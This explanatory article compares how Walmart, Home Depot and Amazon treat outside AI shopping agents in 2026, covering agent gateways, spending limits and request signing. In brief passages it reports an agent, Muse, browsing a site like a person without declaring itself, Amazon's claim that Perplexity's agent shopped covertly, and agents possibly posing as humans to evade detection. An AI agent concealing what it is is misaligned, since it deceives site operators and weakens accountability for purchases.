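# How Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon treat outside AI shopping agents

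## How AI agents shop, and what a retailer can do about them

An AI shopping agent is software that carries out the steps of a purchase for a person, from search to payment. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up a cordless drill at several shops, put the cheapest one in a cart, fill in the delivery address and pay. Some retailers make their own agents. An outside agent is one made by another company. For example, Muse, made by Facebook's parent company Meta, is an outside agent when it shops on Walmart.com.

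Outside AI shopping agents came into wide use in the United States in autumn 2026, and large retailers had to decide whether to let them in. Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon made different decisions. US online retail sales reached $340.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of all retail sales, according to the Census Bureau figures in International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Agents probably account for a small part of these sales so far.

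An outside agent can reach a shop by two routes. On the browser route, it reads, clicks and types on the pages built for people. On the machine route, it uses a connection built for software to ask for products and place orders without opening a web page. The route determines most of what the retailer can learn about the agent. To compare the routes, suppose a customer wants a twelve-pack of paper towels for under $25, delivered by Thursday.

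### The browser route

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. Each customer's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. The customer sends the request for paper towels in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse opens the retailer's site and signs in as the customer, using a password the customer typed or stored earlier. Meta keeps the password in separate storage so that Muse can use it without seeing it.

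Browser agents generally work in a loop. The software gives the AI model a copy of the current page, as text or as a picture. The model picks the next action, such as typing "paper towels" into the search box or clicking the third result. The browser carries out the action and the software sends the new page to the model. Checking the price, the pack size and the delivery date can each take one or more rounds of this loop, and a pop-up or a changed layout can add several.

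Muse asks the customer for approval before it buys anything. It can then pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number, which Muse enters in the checkout form, so the shop doesn't receive the customer's real card details. A second program, which Meta calls Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

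Very little of this is visible to the retailer. Its servers receive a correct password, a series of page requests from a browser, a delivery address and a valid card. The browser also sends a line of text identifying itself, but the visiting software can write anything there. The retailer is left with circumstantial clues, such as requests that come from a data centre instead of a home connection, evenly timed clicks, and a mouse pointer that never wanders. Some human customers, such as those using a company network or a privacy service, look much the same, so a retailer that acts on these clues will sometimes mistake a paying customer for an agent.

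The retailer also learns less about the purchase itself. Greg Buzek, president of the research firm IHL Group, says in Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026) that Muse can collect Amazon's prices and descriptions while Amazon may not find out who is shopping, what that person wants or why one product was chosen. Once the agent signs in to order, the retailer does know whose account it is and what went into the cart. But the agent can compare products beforehand, signed out or on other sites, and the customer's reasons stay in the conversation with the agent.

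### The machine route

Here the retailer runs a service for software alongside its website. The agent sends a query with fields such as a search term, a maximum price and a postcode. The service returns a list of matching products in a fixed format, with an identifier, price, stock level and delivery date for each. The agent's model picks one, and the agent sends back its identifier with an instruction to add it to the cart. Once the customer approves, the agent sends another instruction to place the order. The customer usually signs in with the retailer once, in advance, and authorises the agent, so that the order is tied to the right account. The retailer then issues a token, a long string of characters that represents this permission, which the agent presents instead of a password.

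For this to work with many agents and many shops without a separate program for each pairing, both sides need a shared format. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 as a standard for linking AI models to outside services. A service that follows it offers a list of "tools", each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it takes. A shop might offer one tool for searching its catalogue, another for filling a cart and a third for ordering. The agent's software gives this list to the model, and the model requests a tool and fills in the inputs. The software then sends the request to the shop and returns the result to the model.

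The protocol is general enough to serve a calendar as well as a store, and it does not define a cart, a discount or a refund. Biometric Update's *With Gemini integration, Walmart joins effort to infuse AI* reported that Google added a shopping layer in January 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which works with the Model Context Protocol and which Google developed with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. According to RetailWire, it lets agents deal directly with a retailer's commerce systems, while the retailer can still place its own offers and loyalty prompts in the conversation and keep control of the customer relationship. On 11 January Walmart (2026) announced a service of this sort, which it built itself, inside Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Customers can add products they pick in the chat to a cart they already have open at Walmart or at Sam's Club, its warehouse chain.

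A retailer sees far more on this route because each request can carry the credentials of the agent's maker as well as the customer's token, which show which agent is calling and for whom. The retailer can count agent orders separately, limit what an agent may do, and cut off one agent without affecting the customer's own access. A fixed format also helps the agent by removing most of the guesswork. Walmart describes its customer-facing site as slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

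However, a retailer that builds a machine route cannot assume that agents will take it. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, described a small trial with a tool that Loosemore runs for looking up British rubbish-collection dates. The tool has a website, an ordinary programming interface and a Model Context Protocol server. A friend in the United States asked Muse to find the collection dates for a brother's house in Britain. Instead of using either of the connections built for software, Muse moved through the website as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. The trial covered only one errand, on a site that sells nothing, and Meta may change how Muse picks its route.

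### What a retailer can do

By default, a retailer does nothing about agents, and at first this causes no problems. Some agents on the browser route buy, and their orders look like any others. But when a customer later disputes an order, the retailer cannot tell from its records whether a person or a program placed it.

A retailer can instead admit agents on conditions, the most obvious being that they identify themselves. It may also want to know whose agents they are. An unsupported claim of identity is easy to fake. For stronger evidence, an agent's maker can sign each request with a cryptographic key, and the retailer can check the signature against a published key. Because this requires the maker's cooperation, conditions work best on companies that want a lasting relationship with the retailer.

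Building a separate route for agents goes further, because the retailer then decides what an agent can request. Walmart launched one, the Agent Gateway, on 21 October 2026, as one of the measures in its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). It admits agents that register and follow Walmart's terms. Few retailers can do the same, because an agent can only search a catalogue whose sizes, materials and stock levels are in structured fields. A survey in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) found that just 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read.

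The remaining choice is to block agents by contract, by technical means or in court. Amazon has used all three. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported that Amazon tells Muse's users in a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use, the contract with visitors to its store. A contract term is easy to write but does not stop software by itself. Technical blocking works only if the retailer can recognise an agent, which on the browser route depends on the clues described above. Better detection also gives makers a reason to make their agents look more like people, if they are willing to do that.

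A lawsuit is slow and targets one company at a time, but it can produce a court order that binds that company even if its agent passes for a human visitor. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly making purchases on Amazon through the agent in its Comet browser.

A retailer can combine these choices. For example, it can build a machine route for the agents it approves and block the rest, or ban agents in its contract but not enforce the ban. Its published policy is therefore only part of the evidence of how it treats agents.

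### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

Retailers had dealt with outside agents before. By September 2026, the Perplexity suit was ten months old and the Gemini partnership was eight months old. The new element was Muse, a free agent from Meta, which has billions of users. Meta announced it on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Most people can use it without paying, and heavier users can choose plans at $20 or $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. The launch came eleven weeks before Thanksgiving, when the busiest season in American retail begins.

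Two weeks later, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. On 1 October, Hutchinson (2026) reported that Muse had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users, citing Yahoo Finance and data from Sensor Tower, an outside firm that estimates app use.

Two figures of "more than 10 million" appeared three weeks after that, one for downloads and one for accounts. The Straits Times carried the download figure, which is an estimate by Sensor Tower. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported Meta's own count of accounts, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave to analysts on 21 October. He said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. Each figure makes the other more plausible, but they measure different things, because one person can download the app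 twice or never sign up, and Muse also runs on a website that needs no download.

Neither of them counts purchases. The closest thing to evidence on buying is Zuckerberg's remark that demand was so high that Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That suggests real spending, but it doesn't show how much went to any one retailer. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it has a direct interest in which shops stay open to its agent.

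Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its always-on agents, called Dots, in September. On 21 October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet to subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Duet as an app in which its model Claude works as a proactive agent. Duet runs in the background across the apps a user has connected, and can buy things online with the user's approval. A retailer's rule for Muse would therefore apply to several agents, from companies with very large customer bases. Sataua (2026) noted in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* that the agents' makers were asking people to hand over their inboxes and credit cards.

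It is less clear whether shoppers want this as much as the download charts suggest. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Huxiu, only 11% of consumers would let AI decide on low-risk everyday purchases, and 31% would let it narrow the options. A YouGov poll cited by EMARKETER found 42% of US adults at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them, but YouGov asked about an agent that would get the best possible price, which no agent can guarantee. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News that Muse's success was an important step but not yet a tipping point. That seems about right for September. The retailers could not wait for better surveys because agents were already visiting their sites, and by the end of October all three had taken a position.

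| Retailer | Position on outside agents at the end of October 2026 | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Admits agents that register and keep its terms. Controls for customers, including spending limits, due in November. | Announced 21 October; Walmart, PYMNTS |
| Home Depot | Will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. In talks with Meta about how Muse should do so. | Chief information officer Angie Brown, reported 29 October; PYMNTS |
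| Amazon | Shuts out other companies' agents, including Muse since September. Amazon's own agents buy from other retailers' sites. | Reported 22 October; The Straits Times |

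## Walmart admits agents that register and keep its terms

Walmart published its policy on 21 October 2026, in an unsigned post on its corporate news site. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes much of it. Walmart's starting point is that customers should be able to shop "through the apps and agents they choose", with clear permissions and controls. Walmart wrote that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone", but it wants to offer the most trusted service to customers who do try it.

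Walmart complained that agents on the browser route currently sign in as the customer, so the order history doesn't show which orders the agent placed. A household that finds three bags of dog food there can't tell whether a teenager or Muse bought them. Walmart also complained that agents can be slow and make errors because they get stuck on pages designed for people.

Both complaints are reasons to give agents a different way in rather than keep them out. Walmart announced the Agent Gateway, the Agent Profile and a set of agent terms, which together provide one. Walmart presumably has commercial motives too, because a retailer that can identify each agent can count the sales that agent brings and bargain with its maker.

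### The Agent Gateway

The Agent Gateway is Walmart's programmatic route for outside agents. Rijo found a separate, undated page on Walmart.com where agent makers can request access. Walmart describes the programme there as early and invitation-only, so it decides which makers can register.

It is not clear whether the gateway uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shared format that Walmart helped Google develop. If it does, an agent maker that already supports the protocol would have little extra work. Otherwise, each maker has to write software for Walmart alone, which is easier for a company of Meta's size than for a start-up.

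According to MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026), the gateway lets consumers shop across Walmart's websites and its marketplace, where other companies sell through Walmart.com. A customer who asks for paper towels could get an offer from an unfamiliar seller, so the seller's name is worth checking before approving the order.

Walmart says an agent may also be able to look up something the customer buys regularly without seeing the rest of the order history, EconoTimes reported. If the customer asked for "the usual coffee" on the browser route, Muse would have to open the order history and read through the customer's other purchases to find it. With the gateway, Walmart can presumably search the history on its own servers and send back only the coffee entry.

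That stops an agent from copying the whole history at once, but the agent still learns something from each answer. After requests for the usual coffee, nappies and allergy tablets, it can infer that the customer has a baby at home and probably hay fever. The agent's maker decides what happens to that information, so Walmart can't promise that Meta will delete it. *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, by the news desk of the small technology company KBY Technologies, reports that, by Walmart's own account, the agent's privacy policy applies to whatever the agent receives, and the maker handles whatever the customer shares with its app.

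### The Agent Profile

An Agent Profile is a separate entry for one agent inside a customer's Walmart account. Walmart compares it to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card". The account holder stays in charge, sets a limit and can see what the other person has bought. A customer with two agents could therefore give them different limits and check their orders separately.

Walmart outlined the set-up in October. The Verge then reproduced Walmart's instructions when the system went live in November, according to KBY Technologies. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence for the paper towels:

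1. The customer asks Muse for the paper towels in Muse's own app.
2. Muse sends the customer to Walmart to sign in, and then the customer returns to Muse.
3. Walmart automatically creates a profile for Muse, because Muse has not shopped through the gateway for this customer before. The customer finishes setting it up, including the spending limit, when the first item goes into the cart.
4. The customer pays inside the conversation, with a card saved in the Walmart account.

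On the browser route, Meta stores the customer's Walmart password. A break-in at Meta would expose less if the customer used the gateway, because the customer gives the password directly to Walmart, which charges a card it already holds.

By default, the customer must approve every purchase, but customers can choose to let the agent buy on its own up to a limit. KBY Technologies considers the default the most important of Walmart's choices, and would worry most about a limit that someone sets once and forgets. That seems right, because the limit is most useful to the customers who think about it least. Walmart may still ask for another confirmation when an order is within the limit. The press accounts don't make its reasons for asking clear, but a new delivery address or a sudden run of orders would be obvious ones.

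Muse already asks for the customer's approval before it buys anything, but that safeguard depends on Meta's software working as Meta intends. Walmart enforces its own approval rule through the profile in the customer's Walmart account, so it can refuse an order that breaks the profile's settings even if a misread instruction or a malicious web page led Muse to place it. A retailer on the browser route can't do this, because it doesn't know that an agent is buying.

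The customer can withdraw an agent's access or delete its profile at any time without affecting anything else. On the browser route, the nearest equivalent is to remove the password from Muse. A customer who no longer trusts the agent at all would need to change the Walmart password and sign in again on every other device.

### What a $100 limit allows

Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples of spending limits, but Rijo notes that the customer picks the figure. More seriously, he found that Walmart did not say whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month.

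Suppose a customer sets a limit of $100. The agent places an order for $62 on Monday 2 November and another for $55 on Tuesday. If the limit applies to each order, both orders go through and the agent spends $117. If it applies to the total, the second order fails because only $38 is left. The gap between the two readings grows over time, as the last column shows.

| What the $100 limit might apply to | Monday's $62 order | Tuesday's $55 order | Most the agent could spend in November |
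|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | Passes | Passes | No maximum |
| Each day | Passes | Passes | $3,000 |
| Each month | Passes | Fails | $100 |
| The total, until the customer raises it | Passes | Fails | $100 |

The two orders would also exceed a daily limit if the agent placed them on the same day. Under a per-order limit, an agent could get a $180 cart through by splitting it into two $90 orders, perhaps for a harmless reason, such as the items coming from two sellers. Walmart can ask for extra confirmation, which might catch this, but a customer can't count on it.

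A $100 limit could reasonably mean a cap on total spending or a threshold for each order. Walmart compares the limit to a credit card's, which applies to everything the cardholder owes, and that suggests a total. But Walmart also presents the limit as the alternative to approving every purchase, which suggests that the agent must ask only about orders over $100.

Walmart does not appear to have said publicly since then whether the spending limit applies to each order. In the November instructions, as KBY Technologies relays them, the customer just sets "a spending limit". The set-up screen may well be clearer than the press coverage. A customer who can't tell is safer assuming that the limit applies to each order, since the agent could spend the most that way.

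### The agent terms

Walmart published the agent terms with the other two parts, and they apply at both Walmart and Sam's Club. KBY Technologies and EconoTimes give similar accounts of the main clauses. Apart from the approval rules, they are as follows:

- The agent does not receive the customer's card details, and it cannot add or change a payment method.
- The agent may reach only the information that the task requires and the customer has allowed.
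- The agent must not act beyond what the shopper intends.
- Walmart will block agents that break the terms from its site.

Walmart also committed to applying its returns process even if an agent does not act as the customer intended, although this does not settle every question about who pays for a wrong purchase. It committed to showing agents the same prices as people ("We price products, not people") and any offers and fees before the purchase.

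The price commitment addresses the risk that a retailer will charge more when an agent's request suggests how much its customer is willing to pay. If Muse requests paper towels for at most $25, a retailer without such a rule could quote $24.90 for a pack it sells to everyone else for $19. Customers can check whether Walmart keeps this commitment by comparing the agent's price with the one on Walmart.com.

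The clauses differ in how much they rely on the honesty of the agent's maker. The rule on card details relies on it very little, because an agent has no card number to leak if Walmart never sends one through the gateway. The rule about the shopper's intentions is much weaker, because the customer states them in a conversation with Muse and Walmart receives only the resulting request. If the customer asked for unscented detergent and Muse ordered lavender, the order would look normal to Walmart. Walmart would probably learn of the mistake only from a complaint or a return, and many customers would use the detergent without reporting it.

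Likewise, Walmart can easily block an agent on the gateway, but on the browser route it would have to recognise the agent first. The threat of blocking therefore works best against makers that have already registered and have something to lose.

As for agents that never register, Walmart acknowledged in October that "agents may shop on Walmart's site through a web browser", but complained that this works badly. That is far from a ban, but it isn't clearly an invitation either. Walmart's general Terms of Use, which bind every visitor, are a separate document, so an unregistered agent has two sets of rules to worry about. According to ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use*, a page that tracks changes to them, Walmart revised these terms with effect from 9 September 2026, including the restrictions on AI and on scraping, the bulk copying of a site's data by software. Meta had announced Muse the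 day before, but this is probably a coincidence, since companies rarely rewrite their terms overnight.

### From ChatGPT to Muse

Walmart had been preparing for outside agents for well over a year. In May 2025, Walmart (2025) compared shopping with an agent to "a sophisticated web search" that could also make the purchase. It expected to build the infrastructure with the agents' providers. It also expected that customers would have to train their agents by telling them their budgets and preferred brands, sizes, colours and stores, and by giving them feedback over time.

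In the 2025 plan, the customer told the agent the budget, and the agent might ignore or misunderstand it. An Agent Profile now puts the limit in the customer's Walmart account. Walmart seems to have decided that teaching the agent was not enough, at least for spending.

Walmart's early idea of having outside agents communicate with its own also survived almost unchanged. PYMNTS's *Walmart Prepares for a Future Where AI Shops for Consumers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, described the company as working towards this. At that point Walmart's agents could handle basic tasks such as reordering groceries, and the company was training them on broader requests, such as planning a themed birthday party. Sparky, the shopping assistant in Walmart's app and on its website, came out of this work.

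In October 2025 Walmart announced a partnership with OpenAI. The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way* reported that customers would soon be able to find and buy Walmart products in a ChatGPT conversation, using an OpenAI feature called Instant Checkout, without looking through search results or filling a cart. Walmart said it wanted shopping that understood personal preferences and could predict what a customer needed. But the customer never had to leave ChatGPT, and Walmart's own site and assistant played no part in the conversation.

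The Gemini partnership followed in January 2026, and Walmart also placed Sparky inside other companies' assistants. Rijo quotes Walmart's list of sales channels, which by October 2026 included "Sparky and conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others". This helps Walmart because when a ChatGPT user asks about paper towels, Walmart's own software can answer, using what the company knows about its stock and customers. Walmart said it was aiming for a "multi-agent ecosystem" in which customers can still choose.

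Walmart kept promoting its own assistant, Sparky. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) reported on 5 November, between the gateway's announcement and its launch, that Sparky could now recognise images and build a customer's cart, both online and in stores. Walmart presumably prefers customers to start with Sparky, because then no other company is involved.

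Walmart has also made modest claims about what agents will do. According to Digital Commerce 360, Walmart executive Daniel Danker complained that many people confuse agentic commerce with "robotic commerce", in which the customer hands control to a computer. Danker saw it as a more sophisticated version of the repeat order, and gave groceries as an example of a recurring purchase that software could automate. The Agent Profile suits such purchases well, because someone who buys the same $60 of groceries every week can set a limit and has little reason to approve each order.

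### The launch with Muse

The gateway's first live use was in late November, when Walmart opened it to Muse so that customers could find and buy Black Friday deals. One of the suggested requests was for a deal on a television. Unlike weekly groceries, a television is an expensive, one-off purchase, and the customer can't tell the agent to get the usual one. Most customers would want to approve the purchase themselves, whatever limit they had set.

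Walmart launched Agent Profiles on either 23 or 24 November. The Verge reported on 23 November that the rollout was under way, according to KBY Technologies. Walmart had first told The Verge that the launch would be delayed until the 24th, then said it would go ahead on the 23rd. Walmart's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, is dated 24 November and begins "Starting today". The system probably went live on Monday the 23rd, with Walmart announcing it on Tuesday as planned. On either date, Walmart roughly kept its October promise to deliver Agent Profiles within a month, and was ready for Black Friday on the 27th.

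PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported that Walmart described the result as "one experience" that combines finding a product and buying it. According to The Verge, Muse finds and buys the deals through Sparky. The customer tells Muse what to look for, Muse passes a request to Sparky, and Sparky supplies Walmart's products. This closely resembles the plan for outside agents to communicate with Walmart's own.

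Muse was the first agent on the gateway. Walmart said that other agents and apps were "on the way", but it does not seem to have named any of them by early December. People can also shop at Walmart through ChatGPT and Gemini, which have their own integrations, but it is unclear whether those two will also get Agent Profiles. It is also unclear how well the system works in practice, since it has been live for less than two weeks and most of the evidence so far is Walmart's own description. KBY Technologies, which had not been able to test the system, called it a sensible first design and wanted to see figures on how often agents make mistakes.

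### How open is Walmart?

Press reports in October presented Walmart as Amazon's opposite. *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, drew this contrast. *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) used the same verb, though its headline added "with some guardrails". "Welcomes" may be too generous, because Walmart chooses which agents may use the gateway, writes the terms and decides when an agent has broken them. The gateway is therefore open only to agents that Walmart approves.

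This accurately describes the gateway. Walmart says customers can use the agents they choose, but the gateway currently offers only one. A customer who prefers an agent from a small company must wait for Walmart to invite that company. Until then, the agent can try the browser route, which has the problems Walmart said it wanted to solve: the agent gets no profile or spending limit, and its orders mix with the customer's own.

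Walmart's decision to start with one large partner is reasonably defensible. The gateway handles real card payments, and Walmart launched it in the busiest week of the retail year, when a careful company would limit access. Meta also had more users to offer than almost anyone else. An invitation-only beta is weak evidence of whom Walmart will admit later. The objection will be much weaker if Walmart publishes clear criteria and admits any agent that meets them. If the gateway still serves only a handful of very large AI companies a year from now, it will look more like a set of business partnerships than a system open to any qualified agent.

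The second part of the objection would apply even if Walmart admitted every agent. In *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Manic (2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse gets to choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks the list. Suppose Walmart has 60 packs of paper towels that fit the customer's request, and Muse receives ten of them. However carefully Muse compares those ten, it may miss the best of the 60. The customer sees only Muse's recommendation and may believe that Muse has searched the whole shop.

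Walmart also ranks the products on its website, and few shoppers look beyond the first page of results, but a person, or an agent using a browser, can sort by price, open the fifth page or search again with a brand name. An agent using the gateway can do only what Walmart has built into the connection, and it is unclear how many of these options Walmart allows. Muse could still protect the customer by checking the price of the same paper towels at another shop, if that shop allows it access.

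## Home Depot admits agents that say what they are and whom they serve

Home Depot has said far less than Walmart about outside agents. In October 2026 Angie Brown, its chief information officer, said the company will admit AI agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot was also talking with Meta about how Muse should do this. PYMNTS reported both points on 29 October. Little else about the policy is public, and Home Depot does not appear to have published agent terms, a registration page or a start date.

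Brown speaks with some authority, since she has worked at Home Depot for 27 years and shares responsibility for its technology with two other executives, including Jordan Broggi, who runs the online store (Fortune, 2026). But her remarks don't change the terms of use on Home Depot's website. An agent's maker would still need to read those terms, which may restrict automated visits that Brown would allow.

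The condition also leaves unclear whether admitted agents may only search the catalogue or may pay as well. Other retailers treat these as separate permissions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.

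It is also unclear when an agent must name its customer. If the agent can wait until checkout, the rule adds little, because a delivery order already includes a name and an address. If the agent must name the customer on the first page, Home Depot would be asking more of agents than of people, who can browse the site without signing in and can pay cash in a store.

### How an agent can identify itself

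Suppose a contractor asks Muse to order drywall from Home Depot. Muse can identify itself most easily by adding its name to the identifying text its browser already sends. But if Home Depot admits any visitor that sends that name, a program collecting prices for a competitor can get in by sending it too.

Home Depot could compare the visitor's internet address with a list that Meta publishes. Websites have long checked search engines' crawlers this way. This check works less well for agents that run in a browser on the customer's computer, because their requests come from the customer's home connection.

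A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, sets out a common way for automated visitors to sign their requests. With Muse it would work roughly like this:

1. Meta creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before Muse requests a page, Meta's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the name of the site that Muse is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
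3. Muse sends the signature with the request and says where to find Meta's public key.
4. Home Depot fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request. If the two match, somebody with Meta's private key signed it.

A price-collecting program that intercepted one of these signatures couldn't use it on another site or after it expired. Home Depot can also stop the program from reusing it on HomeDepot.com before then by requiring a different random number in each signature and rejecting repeats.

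The signature shows which company controls the agent, but not whether that company is trustworthy. A fraudster can register a web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Home Depot therefore also needs a list of acceptable agent makers, either its own or someone else's. Visa announced one such scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature, but Visa vets the agents. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can pass on details that help the shop recognise an existing customer. Relying on Visa would save Home Depot work, but it would let a card company largely decide which agents get in.

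A valid signature from Meta doesn't show which of Muse's millions of users wants the drywall. To link the request to a customer's account, Home Depot would need to issue a customer token, as retailers do on the machine route. The token proves only that someone who could sign in to the account gave permission, which could be the contractor, an office manager or someone who stole the password.

A simple token also works for anyone who holds it, including someone who stole it. Home Depot can reduce this risk by accepting Muse's tokens only in requests that carry Meta's signature, because a thief would then need Meta's private key too.

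None of this shows that the contractor asked for 40 sheets. If Muse misheard "fourteen", Home Depot would receive a correctly signed request, with a valid token, for the wrong amount. To catch the mistake, the contractor would have to approve the final cart in a way that Home Depot can check, either on Home Depot's own page or with a digital signature made on the contractor's phone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a separate standard from 2025, includes signed approvals like this, which it calls mandates. People sometimes approve without reading, so the mistake could still get through.

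| What Home Depot receives | Who made the agent | Whose account it is using | Whether the customer wants 40 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Muse" | Claimed | Unknown until sign-in | Unknown |
| Meta's signature | Proved | Unknown until sign-in | Unknown |
| Meta's signature and a customer token | Proved | Proved | Unknown, though someone with access to the account let Muse use it |
| Meta's signature, a token and a signed approval of the cart | Proved | Proved | Very likely, if the customer read the cart |

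Brown's condition covers both the agent and the customer, so Home Depot would need a signature and a token to check it properly. It could also accept the agent's claims without checking them. The talks with Meta presumably include this choice.

### The banks ask for the same disclosure

A group of large international banks has published principles for agent purchases, the first of which is almost the same as Home Depot's condition. Under this principle, which Loosemore quotes, all parties should know when an AI agent is helping with a transaction and "on whose behalf they are acting".

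The banks' version goes further in one respect, because "all parties" presumably includes the bank and the payment company as well as the shop. If the contractor disputes the charge for the drywall, the bank will want to know whether the contractor or Muse placed the order. If the agent identified itself only to Home Depot, that would satisfy Brown, but the bank might still see an ordinary card payment.

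Loosemore called the principles sensible but was unsure whether agents' makers would adopt this one, and suggested that avoiding liability might be one reason not to. He also worried about an arms race in which agents pretend to be people and websites try to catch them, with consumers losing out either way.

Any rule that relies on disclosure risks penalizing honest agents, because they become subject to the shop's conditions while an undeclared agent may be treated like a human visitor. Home Depot's rule would have this effect unless the company can also detect undeclared agents or give declared ones something useful in return.

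### Why Home Depot might want to know

Home Depot doesn't seem to have explained the condition publicly. The closest it has come is Brown's comments about AI shopping in general at a retail conference in January 2026, nine months earlier. She told CX Dive that it was "really critical" for Home Depot to take part in the learning and see what customers do and don't engage with. The company was also studying how to keep its brand voice when customers reach it through chatbots, and how to be open about its use of AI. The show notes for an Omni Talk Retail podcast interview recorded at the same conference describe a bet on learning about shopping agents through several partner platforms at once.

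These aims fit the condition well. Home Depot can't learn much from agents' visits if it can't tell them apart from people's. If 1,000 visitors look at a drill and 30 buy it, the company would want to know whether 400 of the visitors were agents comparing prices. But the connection between the aims and the condition is an inference, since Brown was not explaining an entry rule in January.

Home Depot's trade customers may be another reason for its approach. PYMNTS's *Home Depot’s $43 Billion Quarter Hides a B2B Profitability Test* (2026) concluded from the company's third-quarter results that its business revolves around professional contractors. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Walmart's January AI announcement was mainly for consumers, while Home Depot's covered both professionals and people doing their own repairs.

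Contractors often have accounts with negotiated prices. Suppose drywall costs $16 a sheet on Home Depot's public site, but a contractor's price is $13. If Muse searches for 40 sheets without identifying the contractor, it finds a total of $640. A competitor's price of $580 then looks cheaper, so the contractor pays $60 more than necessary and Home Depot loses a sale it would have made at $520.

It also exposes the $13 price to an outside company. An agent that serves many contractors could see many negotiated prices, and its maker could work out which contractors get the best deals. If Home Depot knows which agent saw each price, it can at least set rules for the agent's maker and cut off any maker that breaks them.

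Drywall is also harder to deliver than paper towels. Omni Talk Retail's notes mention that Home Depot is working on delivery routes that account for gates and narrow roads. A driver with a truck full of building materials may need to phone someone who knows the site better than Muse is likely to, so Home Depot would want the contractor's own contact details even if the agent handles every message before the delivery.

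When a customer returns something without a receipt, a shop can often use the customer's card to look up the purchase. But if Muse paid with one of Link's single-use card numbers, the contractor has no matching card to show. Tying the order to the contractor's account would solve this. Home Depot could also compare return rates for agents and people, and find out whether a particular agent keeps ordering the wrong part.

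### Magic Apron and the advice Home Depot wants to give

Home Depot also has its own assistant to protect, Magic Apron, which answers questions about products and projects. When Home Depot was introducing AI assistance on its website, Broggi told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to match its in-store service, especially for products people might not know well.

*The Home Depot extends AI assistance in local stores* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported that Magic Apron now works in all of Home Depot's more than 2,000 US stores. Shoppers open it in the mobile app or by scanning a code on a sign, and can type, speak or send a picture. According to the January press release that Agile Brand Guide republished, the store version uses local stock and product locations, so it can direct a customer to the right part of an aisle.

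Advice matters more for plumbing than for paper towels. Broggi told Retail Dive that customers particularly like to ask whether a certain faucet is compatible with a certain valve. An outside agent could probably answer correctly most of the time from the product descriptions. When it is wrong, the customer finds out during installation and may well blame the store. Home Depot would presumably prefer the agent to ask Magic Apron, much as Muse shops at Walmart through Sparky, but it does not appear to have announced a similar arrangement for outside agents.

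More money is at stake in larger projects. On 4 December PYMNTS's *Home Depot Expands AI Planning Tool to Lock In Pro Loyalty* (2026) reported new features in Material List Builder AI, which helps contractors plan projects. Contractors who make the list with this tool are already at Home Depot when they are ready to buy. If Muse makes the list instead, it can buy the drywall from Home Depot, the timber from a local yard and the screws from whoever is cheapest. The contractor may save money, but Home Depot would get a smaller order and know less about the project.

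Home Depot has not given this as its reason for requiring agents to identify themselves. It would be a better reason to keep them out, and so far the company has let them in. Brown also told Retail Dive that some customers want help from AI, some know exactly what to search for and others prefer to ask a person in the store. Admitting agents may be another way to serve customers who shop differently.

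### Home Depot's work with Google

After Home Depot announced an expanded deal with Google Cloud on 11 January, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) counted it among the retailers embracing agentic commerce. Home Depot planned to improve Magic Apron and offer shopping in Google Search's AI Mode and the Gemini app.

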